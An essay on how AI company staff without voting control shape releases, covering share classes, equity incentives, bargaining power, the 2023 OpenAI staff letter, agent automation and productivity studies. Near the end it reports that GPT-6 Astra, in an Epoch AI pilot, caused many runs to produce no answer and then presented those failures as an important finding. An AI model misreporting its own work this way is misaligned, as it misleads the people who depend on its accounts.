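# How employees without ownership influence AI companies, and what formal commitments add

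## Who owns an AI company, who votes and who decides

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ thousands of researchers, engineers and testers who write the training code, run the experiments and check new models for dangerous behaviour. Legal authority over each company belongs to a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can remove them. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the board. Many AI researchers own shares, and some are very rich, but they still cannot choose any of the directors.

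### Money and votes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. A plain share carries an economic right, which is a claim on part of the company's value, and a voting right, which is a say in electing directors and in a few large matters such as a merger. If all shares are of this kind, someone with 5 percent of them has 5 percent of the votes and a claim on 5 percent of the value.

A company can separate voting power from economic ownership by creating several classes of share in its charter, the legal document that sets its basic rules. Alphabet, Google's parent, has one class with ten votes a share, one with a single vote and one with none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the ten-vote shares, so they hold about half of all the votes while owning a much smaller part of the company's value. Such arrangements have become more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s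 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with an extreme split between ownership and voting power. Each of its seven co-founders owns a little over 1 percent of the company, but a single special share gives them a combined 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, in stock with no vote on general matters. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, but Anthropic told buyers in its filing that holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome"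 of a vote.

Directors are chosen by vote, and a separate body of law determines whose interests they must serve. In an ordinary corporation such as Alphabet, these are chiefly the shareholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

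Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, sets a loose standard for "balance". A director who is informed and has no personal conflict meets the duty if a person of sound judgement could have approved the decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so members of the public harmed by a model have no claim under this duty. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, 2 percent or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. An Anthropic engineer with $2 million in shares can therefore sue alone, though winning would be harder. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its shareholders would need the full 2 percent, worth about $17 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation in an August 2026 share sale.

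### Three groups of workers

Some of the people who shape a model do not work for the AI company. Outsourcing firms usually employ the data labellers, who write, sort and rate the examples from which a model learns. In 2021 and 2022, the contractor Sama employed 51 labellers in Nairobi to work on ChatGPT, reading violent and graphic material for less than $2 an hour. Labellers employed this way usually hold no equity (shares, or rights to receive them) in the AI company. They also have no manager there to complain to, so their warnings have to go through a supplier that has reason to protect its contract with the company.

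A second group works directly for an AI company and earns only a salary. At the leading companies, this group probably includes few researchers, because stock is a standard part of technical pay. But a new hire can spend some months in much the same position, because stock grants vest, meaning that the employee comes to own the stock in instalments, commonly over four years. Employees who leave lose whatever has not vested.

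Most technical staff at the leading companies belong to the third group, employees with shares but no control. They are "non-owners" only in the sense that their votes are too few to decide anything. They own part of the company, sometimes a stake large enough to make them wealthy anywhere else. "Non-owner employee" here covers both salaried workers with no shares and shareholders without effective votes, and the difference matters most when money might be influencing someone's judgement. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, describes the line between worker and owner at these companies as a gradient. That seems right for economic ownership, but there is a sharp divide between those who have effective votes and those who don't.

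Anthropic created a class of stock for employees that has no economic value and votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust that elects most of the board, which would still leave employees unable to do so without the founders.

### What staff own

The best figures on employee holdings come from Anthropic's listing. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites company filings showing that employees held around 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other awards. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average. The shares went on sale at $83, making the options worth about $80 each and the whole package roughly $235 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average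 employee worth over $40 million*, gives a similar estimate of $232 billion, or about 15 percent of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering.

That is an average of about $44 million across 5,300 employees. The average is misleading because early hires hold so much of the total. Cameron reports an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 of those had more than $100 million. If that is right, the median employee had about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

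OpenAI publishes much less. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all the directors, held 26 percent and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The remaining 47 percent belonged to "current and former employees and investors", with no separate figure for staff. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026, after sales of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. These sales show the minimum that staff once held, but not how much they still hold. A leaked ownership table that Parameter described shows OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with no stake.

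Alphabet, Google's parent company, pays its staff largely in non-voting shares, so a researcher there can accumulate stock for twenty years without gaining any say through it. Alphabet does not report how much stock the employees of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, own as a group.

### One release, from the research team to the board

Non-owners decide a great deal when a company has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it. They have chosen the training data, and they design the tests and write the first account of what the model can do. Most people above them will never rerun the experiments to check that account. Brookings argues that staff shape a model through countless small choices and that even recent hires can change how a company tests one. This fits the way the work is organised, but the evidence comes from the author's own experience and private conversations with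 lab employees and executives, so it is informed but obviously sympathetic to the staff.

Safety reviewers, who are usually employees too, take over next. They compare the test results with the company's frontier safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, if tests suggest that the model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon, a panel of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group examines the result and recommends safeguards. A reviewer can ask for another round of testing, decline to endorse a conclusion, or put a disagreement in writing. Each of these can delay the company, and a written disagreement makes it hard for anyone to claim afterwards that they didn't know. But OpenAI's leadership can reject the panel's recommendations.

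The decision reaches the chief executive or a deputy, and non-owners have no formal say beyond that point. Their remaining influence comes from access to those leaders. An objection the chief executive hears directly from the person who ran the test differs from the same objection summarised by two managers with a launch date to meet. Brookings is confident in staff power but concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the leaders control that money.

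The board is last in the chain of decisions, and for most releases it only supervises the people who decide. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from release decisions. They choose most of the directors but have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Directors get most of their information from executives. Ordinary employees have no vote on the board, but information from them can still change what the board does if it reaches the directors.

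Employees without ownership have the most influence early, while the questions still look technical. An employee who argues in March about which tests to run and what score should count as a failure may affect the release more than one who objects at the launch meeting in June.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what people can do about an organisation they think is going wrong. It distinguishes exit, which is leaving, from voice, which is any attempt to change the organisation from within, such as a complaint, argument, petition or vote. Customers exit by buying from someone else, employees by resigning and shareholders by selling.

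Shares normally give their holders both an exit, because they can sell, and a voice, because they can vote. Holders without an effective vote can still sell, but they lose most of their voice. An AI researcher who owns such shares and dislikes the company's direction can sell them when the rules allow it, but any influence from within has to come through the job.

Hirschman also argued that exit can weaken voice. His starting example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to lorries first, and they would have complained most had they stayed. Public money allowed the railway to survive the lost business. AI companies risk something similar when their most worried employees leave. Brookings mentions lab staff who resigned after finding that they could not affect the company's direction, and adds that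 others take their place, "often with similar ideas". The resignations make future objections less likely unless the replacements do share those ideas, in which case the company loses experience but little dissent.

Exit and voice also support each other. Managers listen more to employees who could plausibly leave, and loyalty, Hirschman's third term, keeps people at the company long enough to argue. Equity affects all three, because employees who leave forfeit unvested stock and a rising share price makes staying more attractive.

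### What a stake does to judgement

One argument for equity as a good influence is that employees who own stock lose money if a reckless release brings lawsuits, a government ban or a loss of customers. This gives them a reason to report a flaw that a worker paid only a salary might leave to someone else. Wealth also makes employees more independent. Fore reports that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading. For the median employee, that was around $1 million, enough to get by after being fired.

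A share price reflects only the harm that comes back to the company. Suppose an employee with $10 million in stock wants to delay a release for more testing, and the delay would lower the share price by 2 percent. The delay would cost that employee $200,000. If the model is released and hurts strangers who never sue, the employee loses no money. The gap between the damage and the shareholder's loss is even wider in a very large disaster, because a shareholder can lose no more than the whole stake, whether the damage is $10 billion or $10 trillion. The same 2 percent drop would also cost Anthropic's staff as a group more than $4 billion, so an employee who asks for a delay is asking colleagues to lose money too.

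When employees can sell their stock matters as much as how much they can sell. Another 35 percent of Anthropic employees' stock becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings, with over half still locked up for longer. Employees who already have the money are freer to speak than those who have a reason to wait until they can sell. A company can strengthen that reason by threatening to cancel even vested equity, as OpenAI once did in its exit paperwork. Some employees also choose to keep stock they could sell. An Anthropic employee share sale earlier in 2026 came in below the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that employees may have been holding out for the listing.

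Evidence on whether stock keeps employees quiet comes mostly from outside AI. In a 2016 paper on companies accused of misreporting their accounts, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found that these companies granted more options to rank-and-file employees during the years of misreporting, and that those granting more were more likely to avoid a whistleblower's allegation. This is what a sceptic of employee shareholding would predict, but it is a correlation, and accounting fraud is an imperfect parallel because exposing it almost always lowers the share price, whereas a safety objection might protect it.

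Brookings is more hopeful, arguing that staff have less incentive than leaders to maximise the stock's value regardless of the consequences. That is plainly true in dollars, since Anthropic's founders are each worth about $19.9 billion. As a share of personal wealth, though, staff may have more at stake. A founder who loses nine-tenths of that fortune is still a billionaire, while a mid-level engineer's stock may be nearly everything they have. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, but this does not clearly remove the incentive, because someone who plans to fund good causes with stock still wants the price to be high.

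In the industry's best-known act of staff solidarity, 738 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter in November 2023 after the board dismissed Altman. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them surely believed in Altman or feared for the company's work. But they were also waiting on a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which the dismissal had put in doubt, so it is hard to tell how much their financial interest influenced them.

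## Estimating how much bargaining power staff have

The letter at OpenAI mattered because the company could not easily run without the people who signed it. Staff's bargaining power is what the company would lose if they withheld their work, compared with what it would lose by agreeing to their demands. The same employees can have a lot of bargaining power over one decision and almost none over another, so they need to estimate it for the decision they want to change.

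### Scarce skills and a shared culture

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) looked at six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers on subjects from autonomous weapons to sexual harassment. Belfield credited their successes to a coherent professional culture and to high demand for a limited supply of talent.

A shared culture helped AI researchers agree on what to ask for. They went to the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and had similar ideas about professional responsibility. Belfield calls them an epistemic community, a term from political science for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and a policy aim. Such groups are most persuasive when an issue is new and still looks technical, and when they can reach decision-makers.

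Managers had reason to listen to staff because replacements were hard to find. Estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from about 22,000 people to 300,000, and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet" because there weren't enough of them to go around. An AI company also can't stockpile its product and wait out a strike, as a carmaker might, because online services need constant maintenance. Belfield saw weaknesses too, mainly that few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. The paper illustrates its argument with prominent campaigns, so it is more useful for explaining why some succeeded than for predicting how often staff will win.

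Belfield left open whether the talent would stay scarce and whether the community would stay cohesive. Talent has stayed scarce at the very top. Brookings repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though it acknowledges that the number had since grown. It puts pay for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more.

Cohesion has probably declined. Belfield worried that newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences would feel less attached to the group. Reis (2025) writes in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that AI workers seem to resist less than they did, and that large AI companies have taken on more military work with less objection from staff. This impression comes from scattered reports rather than a count of protests. Employees also own far more stock than they did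 in 2020, which gives them a common interest unrelated to professional norms.

### When a company has reason to yield

A simple condition turns this into an estimate. A company has reason to yield when:

**number of staff who might leave × probability that each leaves × cost of each loss > cost of yielding**

As an invented example, suppose 60 employees want a company to delay a release by six weeks for more testing. Managers think that if the company refuses, each employee has a 10 percent chance of resigning, and that each resignation would cost $5 million in lost work and recruitment. The expected loss is 60 × 0.10 × $5 million, or $30 million. If the delay would cost $200 million in sales, the company has no financial reason to agree. At the same resignation rate, the group would need more than 400 people for the expected loss to exceed the lost sales.

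Now suppose that 15 of the 60 run the company's training system. Losing each one would cost $40 million, and they have better outside offers, so their chance of leaving is 25 percent. They account for $150 million of expected loss and the other 45 for $22.5 million. The total of $172.5 million is still less than the cost of yielding to a six-week request, and the group would need more than 55 extra signatures from ordinary staff to close the gap. But if it asks for two weeks instead, the cost of yielding drops to about $67 million and the company should agree.

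How much a company must give up to meet employees' demands varies enormously. Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after about 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018, which meant giving up one customer. The 2026 petition for pacing AI development asked for a far larger sacrifice. Managers may also refuse a small request because they expect that granting it would invite more.

The multiplication is misleading when people leave together. In the first example, a 10 percent chance of resignation means that about six of the 60 people are expected to resign. If they have promised to act as a group, it could instead mean a 10 percent chance of losing all 60 at once. If losing them stopped the project and cost $1 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million, more than three times the original figure.

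These inputs are all hard to measure. Pay shows that someone is scarce, but it is a poor measure of how much the company would lose if they left, because the company would also stop paying them. The loss is the work that goes undone until someone else can do it, plus whatever a competitor gains by hiring them. An employee can estimate this by asking which projects would stop next week if a particular colleague left, and for how long.

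The probability of leaving is even harder to estimate. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of tech workers generally. Those figures cover whole careers, so the chance that someone quits over any one release must be far lower. Outside offers raise that chance, while unvested stock or a visa that depends on the job lowers it.

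Staff influence depends on how likely managers think resignations are. An engineer who has privately decided to resign has no influence until somebody finds out, and a convincing bluff works as well as a real threat. The condition also assumes that the decision-maker cares about the loss. A founder with secure voting control may accept a very large loss to release a model first.

### Getting enough people to join

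Most employees would rather sign a letter as one of 300 than as one of three. A lone objector is easy to punish and unlikely to change anything, so even employees who agree with each other can all stay silent while they wait to see what others do. Reis draws on the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver, who argued that collective action needs a critical mass, a minimum of people or money, to start.

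Another sociologist, Mark Granovetter, showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can determine whether a whole group does. In a group of ten engineers, one might sign a petition regardless, another once it has one name, another once it has two, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for nine. All ten sign. But if the engineer who was waiting for one name decides to wait for two, only the first engineer signs, although nine of the ten are exactly as willing as before. A failed petition is therefore weak evidence that staff are content.

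A conditional pledge means nobody has to wait for others to sign first. Each person tells someone they all trust, such as an outside lawyer, how many others must sign before they will. The lawyer publishes the names only when enough people have pledged to meet the conditions of everyone on the list. In the example, all ten names would be published together, including the nervous engineer's. If too few people pledge, management need never learn that anyone tried, and the group avoids looking weak in public.

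Anonymous pledges protect people from retaliation, but they hide information that would help the group. A lawyer can check that every signer works at the company and publish only the total. Managers then know how many people object, but not whether the signers include the team that runs the training system, so they can't judge how much losing them would disrupt the company's work. Publishing the number of signers in each department is a reasonable compromise if the departments are large enough that individual signers can't be identified.

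No pledge system makes people carry out a threat. Employees give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning, and managers know it. A pledge to resign on a stated date is more credible, but fewer people will make one.

Joining also becomes easier as more employees join, until staying out is the risky choice. An employee who hasn't signed a letter that nearly everyone else has signed may worry about what colleagues, or a returning boss, will think. When people sign for that reason, the number of signatures overstates how strongly they agree.

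### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, quit that evening. Investors began pressing for Altman's return over the weekend, and by Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had announced that it was hiring both men to run a new AI unit.

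In a letter published that Monday, staff called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they might leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman (City A.M., *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*). The letter said only that they "may choose to resign", so signing it committed nobody to leaving. It also gave an assurance that Microsoft had positions for every OpenAI employee who wanted one (Fox Business, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*).

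About 500 people had signed when the letter first circulated. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), slightly more than the 738 in other counts. Employees had little reason to hold back because senior executives had signed, everyone could watch the total rise, and Microsoft had promised jobs to the whole staff. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman, signed and expressed regret.

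Other employers also wanted OpenAI's researchers. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of those who resigned.

Staff also had a pending share sale to consider. They held units that gave them a claim on OpenAI's profits but no vote. Fortune (2023) reported that the investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, had offered to buy some of these units, that the sale was due to close in early December, and that the buyers had not yet wired the money. It also reported that a venture capital firm had apparently helped draft the letter. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that investors might have to write their holdings down to zero.

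At first, the three directors still holding out seemed willing to test whether staff would leave. They gave way late on Tuesday, when OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return under a new board. Staff did not get everything they had asked for, because Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, kept his seat.

Some of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave later suggested that they wouldn't have. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which relays interviews by Business Insider, quotes a former employee calling the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech's account of the same interviews adds that staff didn't want to work at Microsoft, where they expected to lose their equity and the share sale, and that some felt pressure to sign. These accounts come from only a few anonymous employees out of more than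 700 who signed, but they are consistent with the staff's financial incentives to stay.

The bluff could work because the possible loss was so large. Even a 5 percent chance of a mass departure that destroyed an $86 billion company is an expected loss of $4.3 billion. But OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit and owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. In the letter, staff accused them of saying that the company's destruction could be consistent with that mission. Microsoft's offer undercut this position because, if the staff moved there together, they would build the same kind of models with no nonprofit board above them. Destroying OpenAI would then not have slowed the work.

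Brookings counts the episode as an example of the power of AI talent. The pressure did come from talent, since employees threatened to withdraw their labour and their units carried no votes. But their equity also gave them a reason to sign, and it made them less likely to leave if the board refused, because leaving meant giving it up. Employees with the same skills and no equity would have had less reason to sign, though their threat to leave would have been more believable.

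Staff also had the support of the chief executive, the senior managers and the main investors, but a safety campaign usually has none of these allies. If OpenAI's employees had demanded a six-month pause, Microsoft would have been unlikely to offer them all jobs, and their own units might have lost value. November 2023 is best read as an upper limit on what staff can do when their principles and financial interests align, and is a poor guide to what happens when the two conflict.

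The board that staff defeated existed to oversee the company and had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not sustain that decision. Belfield uses the term "veto player" for someone whose agreement a change requires. Belfield suggests that in the argument over military AI, managers and the US government thought they were the only two players and discovered that employees were a third. OpenAI's directors seem to have made a similar mistake. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and concluded, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, that the board had not expected to destabilise the company.

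This doesn't show that the staff were right about Altman. The board had explained very little, so most people signed without knowing the case against him. Some might have distrusted him but signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse. The lesson for directors is to work out, before a dismissal, who would have to keep working afterwards and what those people would need to hear to stay.

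### When AI does the work

Belfield argued that AI companies depended on highly skilled people and could not operate with only a few staff. By late 2026, companies were handing a growing part of those people's work to AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Claude wrote about 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90 percent in September, according to the company's October securities filing. In August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads work when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, adds that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal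 platform at any one time, and that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

OpenAI instead measures how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results from the company's November report. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rates may have risen simply because researchers learned which tasks to hand over, and outsiders have reason to question any company's own productivity figures.

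If agents can keep a project moving while the company recruits, each resignation does less damage. A walkout that would once have stopped work in a day might take weeks to hurt the company. Long-serving employees may also lose some of the advantage of knowing how everything works, because new hires can ask agents for some of the help they would have needed from colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that attendance fell at the sessions where teams helped researchers fix broken experiments, because agents were good at fixing them. One team had stopped holding the sessions.

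The effect of AI agents on staff bargaining power depends heavily on the job. Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. An engineer who watches training runs has probably lost bargaining power since 2025, while one who builds the systems that serve models to customers may have lost very little.

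On the other hand, automation may make the remaining people more valuable. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. People there still set priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a person to step in at least once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly argues that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work measures how much the company delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

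Both arguments can be true, because they concern different terms in the condition. Automation may reduce the number of people who could walk out while making each departure more harmful to the company. In a survey of 101 people that OpenAI included in its November report, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team shrank by that much, the remaining 60 percent would keep the team's original bargaining power only if each departure harmed the company about two-thirds more than before. That is plausible for someone who decides which experiments to run, but much less so for someone who mainly checks the agents' code.

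A smaller group would at least be easier to organise. Twelve people who all know each other hardly need a lawyer to hold their pledges. But they would probably be senior, well paid and close to the leadership, and a company with only twelve indispensable people can afford to offer each of them a strong incentive to stay.

Even the human edge in research ideas may not last. In November 2025, Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in Anthropic's research sessions held up against the human researcher's 51 percent of the time, rising to 64 percent by April 2026. OpenAI's researchers sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that the human edge would last.

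Contractors have always been easy to replace. Belfield notes the gap in power between a researcher with a doctorate and someone doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Sama employed 51 labellers in Nairobi. If finding and training a replacement for each cost $2,000, again an invented figure, and all 51 were certain to leave, the loss would be $102,000, too little to delay a release by an hour. Contractors with rare expertise, such as doctors who write medical test questions, should have more power, but a supplier can usually find another doctor faster than an AI company can find another head of training. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

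## Judging economic impact from inside the company

Employees who want a company to delay a product or share its profits often base their case on how the product will affect other people's jobs. They know the product better than almost anyone, but its effect on jobs and wages also depends on customers, competitors and the labour market, and AI company staff know little more about those than outsiders do.

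### From a task to the economy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company sells a model that helps an insurer's clerks assess claims. A claim takes a clerk 60 minutes, including 24 spent writing the assessment, and the model cuts the writing time to 16 minutes.

The AI company's staff can study that eight-minute saving fairly well. They can test the model on sample claims, and their logs may record how long clerks spend with it and how often they ask it to try again. The logs don't record how long the same clerk would have taken alone, or how long a supervisor later spent fixing a mistake. To measure the saving properly, someone has to run an experiment that randomly selects which claims get the model's help. Many engineers already know how to do this, because software companies test new features the same way.

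The insurer's output is harder to judge. A claim now takes 52 minutes, so cutting writing time by a third has cut the whole job by 13 percent. The same clerks could settle 15 percent more claims, but they won't if every file has to wait for a doctor's report, or if the insurer has no more claims to settle. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study of software developers, who wrote much more code with AI tools but did not release as much new software. The AI company knows how much the insurer uses the model and what it pays, but usually can't see the insurer's accounts, backlog or staffing. To judge the model's effect, an engineer would also need to know how insurers work and how similar firms without the model were doing.

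The customers that staff hear about are also unusual. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, divides firms into three groups, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI and so far haven't succeeded. Most have not adopted AI on any real scale. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it and gained a lot. An AI company's heaviest users probably come disproportionately from that last group, so staff who generalise from them will overestimate AI's effect on other firms.

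Whether claims clerks lose their jobs depends on how much demand for their work grows when it gets cheaper. An insurer with 100 clerks now needs only 87 to handle the same number of claims, and cheaper processing doesn't cause more accidents, so the number of jobs probably falls. A translation agency with 100 translators might also need 13 percent fewer people for the same work, but if lower prices bring in 30 percent more orders, it needs 113 translators. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that hospitals want more radiologists than before because with AI they can read far more scans.

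Pay and employment can move differently. If the model lets a newcomer work as well as a clerk with ten years' experience, the experienced clerk's pay may fall even while the insurer keeps hiring. The evidence on these effects comes from government surveys, payroll records and job advertisements, which AI companies mostly don't hold. It takes a labour economist to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes employment. Mihov, for example, thinks the big technology companies that blamed AI for layoffs had simply hired too many people during and after the pandemic.

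The last inference is from occupations to the whole economy. If the 13 clerks find other work, the economy gains whatever they now produce. If they stay unemployed, the insurer's output per worker has risen but the country produces no more than before. Governments publish the national accounts, so AI staff have no special access to them. The difficult part is estimating what would have happened without AI, which is a job for a macroeconomist.

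### How well people judge their own speed

Even the time saved on a single task is hard to judge from experience. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on mature software projects they had known for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025.

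The developers predicted that AI would cut their time on tasks by 24 percent, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

The slowdown is now out of date. It came from a small group doing work they already knew extremely well, and the plausible values ranged from 2 to 39 percent. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more here. They were skilled and knew the field, but they did each task only once, with AI or without, so they never saw how long the other way would have taken. An engineer who guesses how much time a model saves an insurance clerk has the same problem, and has never done the clerk's job.

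METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

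Becker and colleagues call these results unreliable and think the true gain was probably larger. More developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Such a trial would be even harder to run at an AI company, where very few engineers work without AI.

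Developers may still be good at telling which tasks AI helps with most. A reanalysis of the later trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speed-up of 6 percent across the whole sample and about 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a large gain. If this result holds up, engineers' rankings of which tasks AI speeds up most deserve more trust than their estimates of how large the speed-up is.

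People also tend to report how much faster they work, though how much more they achieve is more useful to know. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about both between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. This gap is plausible because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week when the project hardly needed one.

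Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had given at least two answers of ten times or more, and found public work to check for two of them. Both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample was far from representative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR recommends that companies wanting to track such gains ask managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on individual staff.

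Usage records aren't enough to determine economic impact either. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. AI companies have far more of these records, but they would still need to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

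METR's newest design avoids that guess by comparing two models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study covers only one task and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. But an AI company could easily copy the method by giving a new model to a random half of its teams first.

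### When 65 percent is a failed task

AI staff mostly judge a new model by its score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The research group Epoch AI tried a more demanding measure. It gave models tasks its own employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a colleague's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, work by the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements on Epoch's list. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

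A model that scores 65 percent on a test may save a person less than 65 percent of the work. Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand. If someone needs two hours to check the model's version and four to repair it, the saving is 40 percent. If the flaw is so hard to fix that starting again is quicker, there is no saving. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI's economic effects have lagged behind its test scores.

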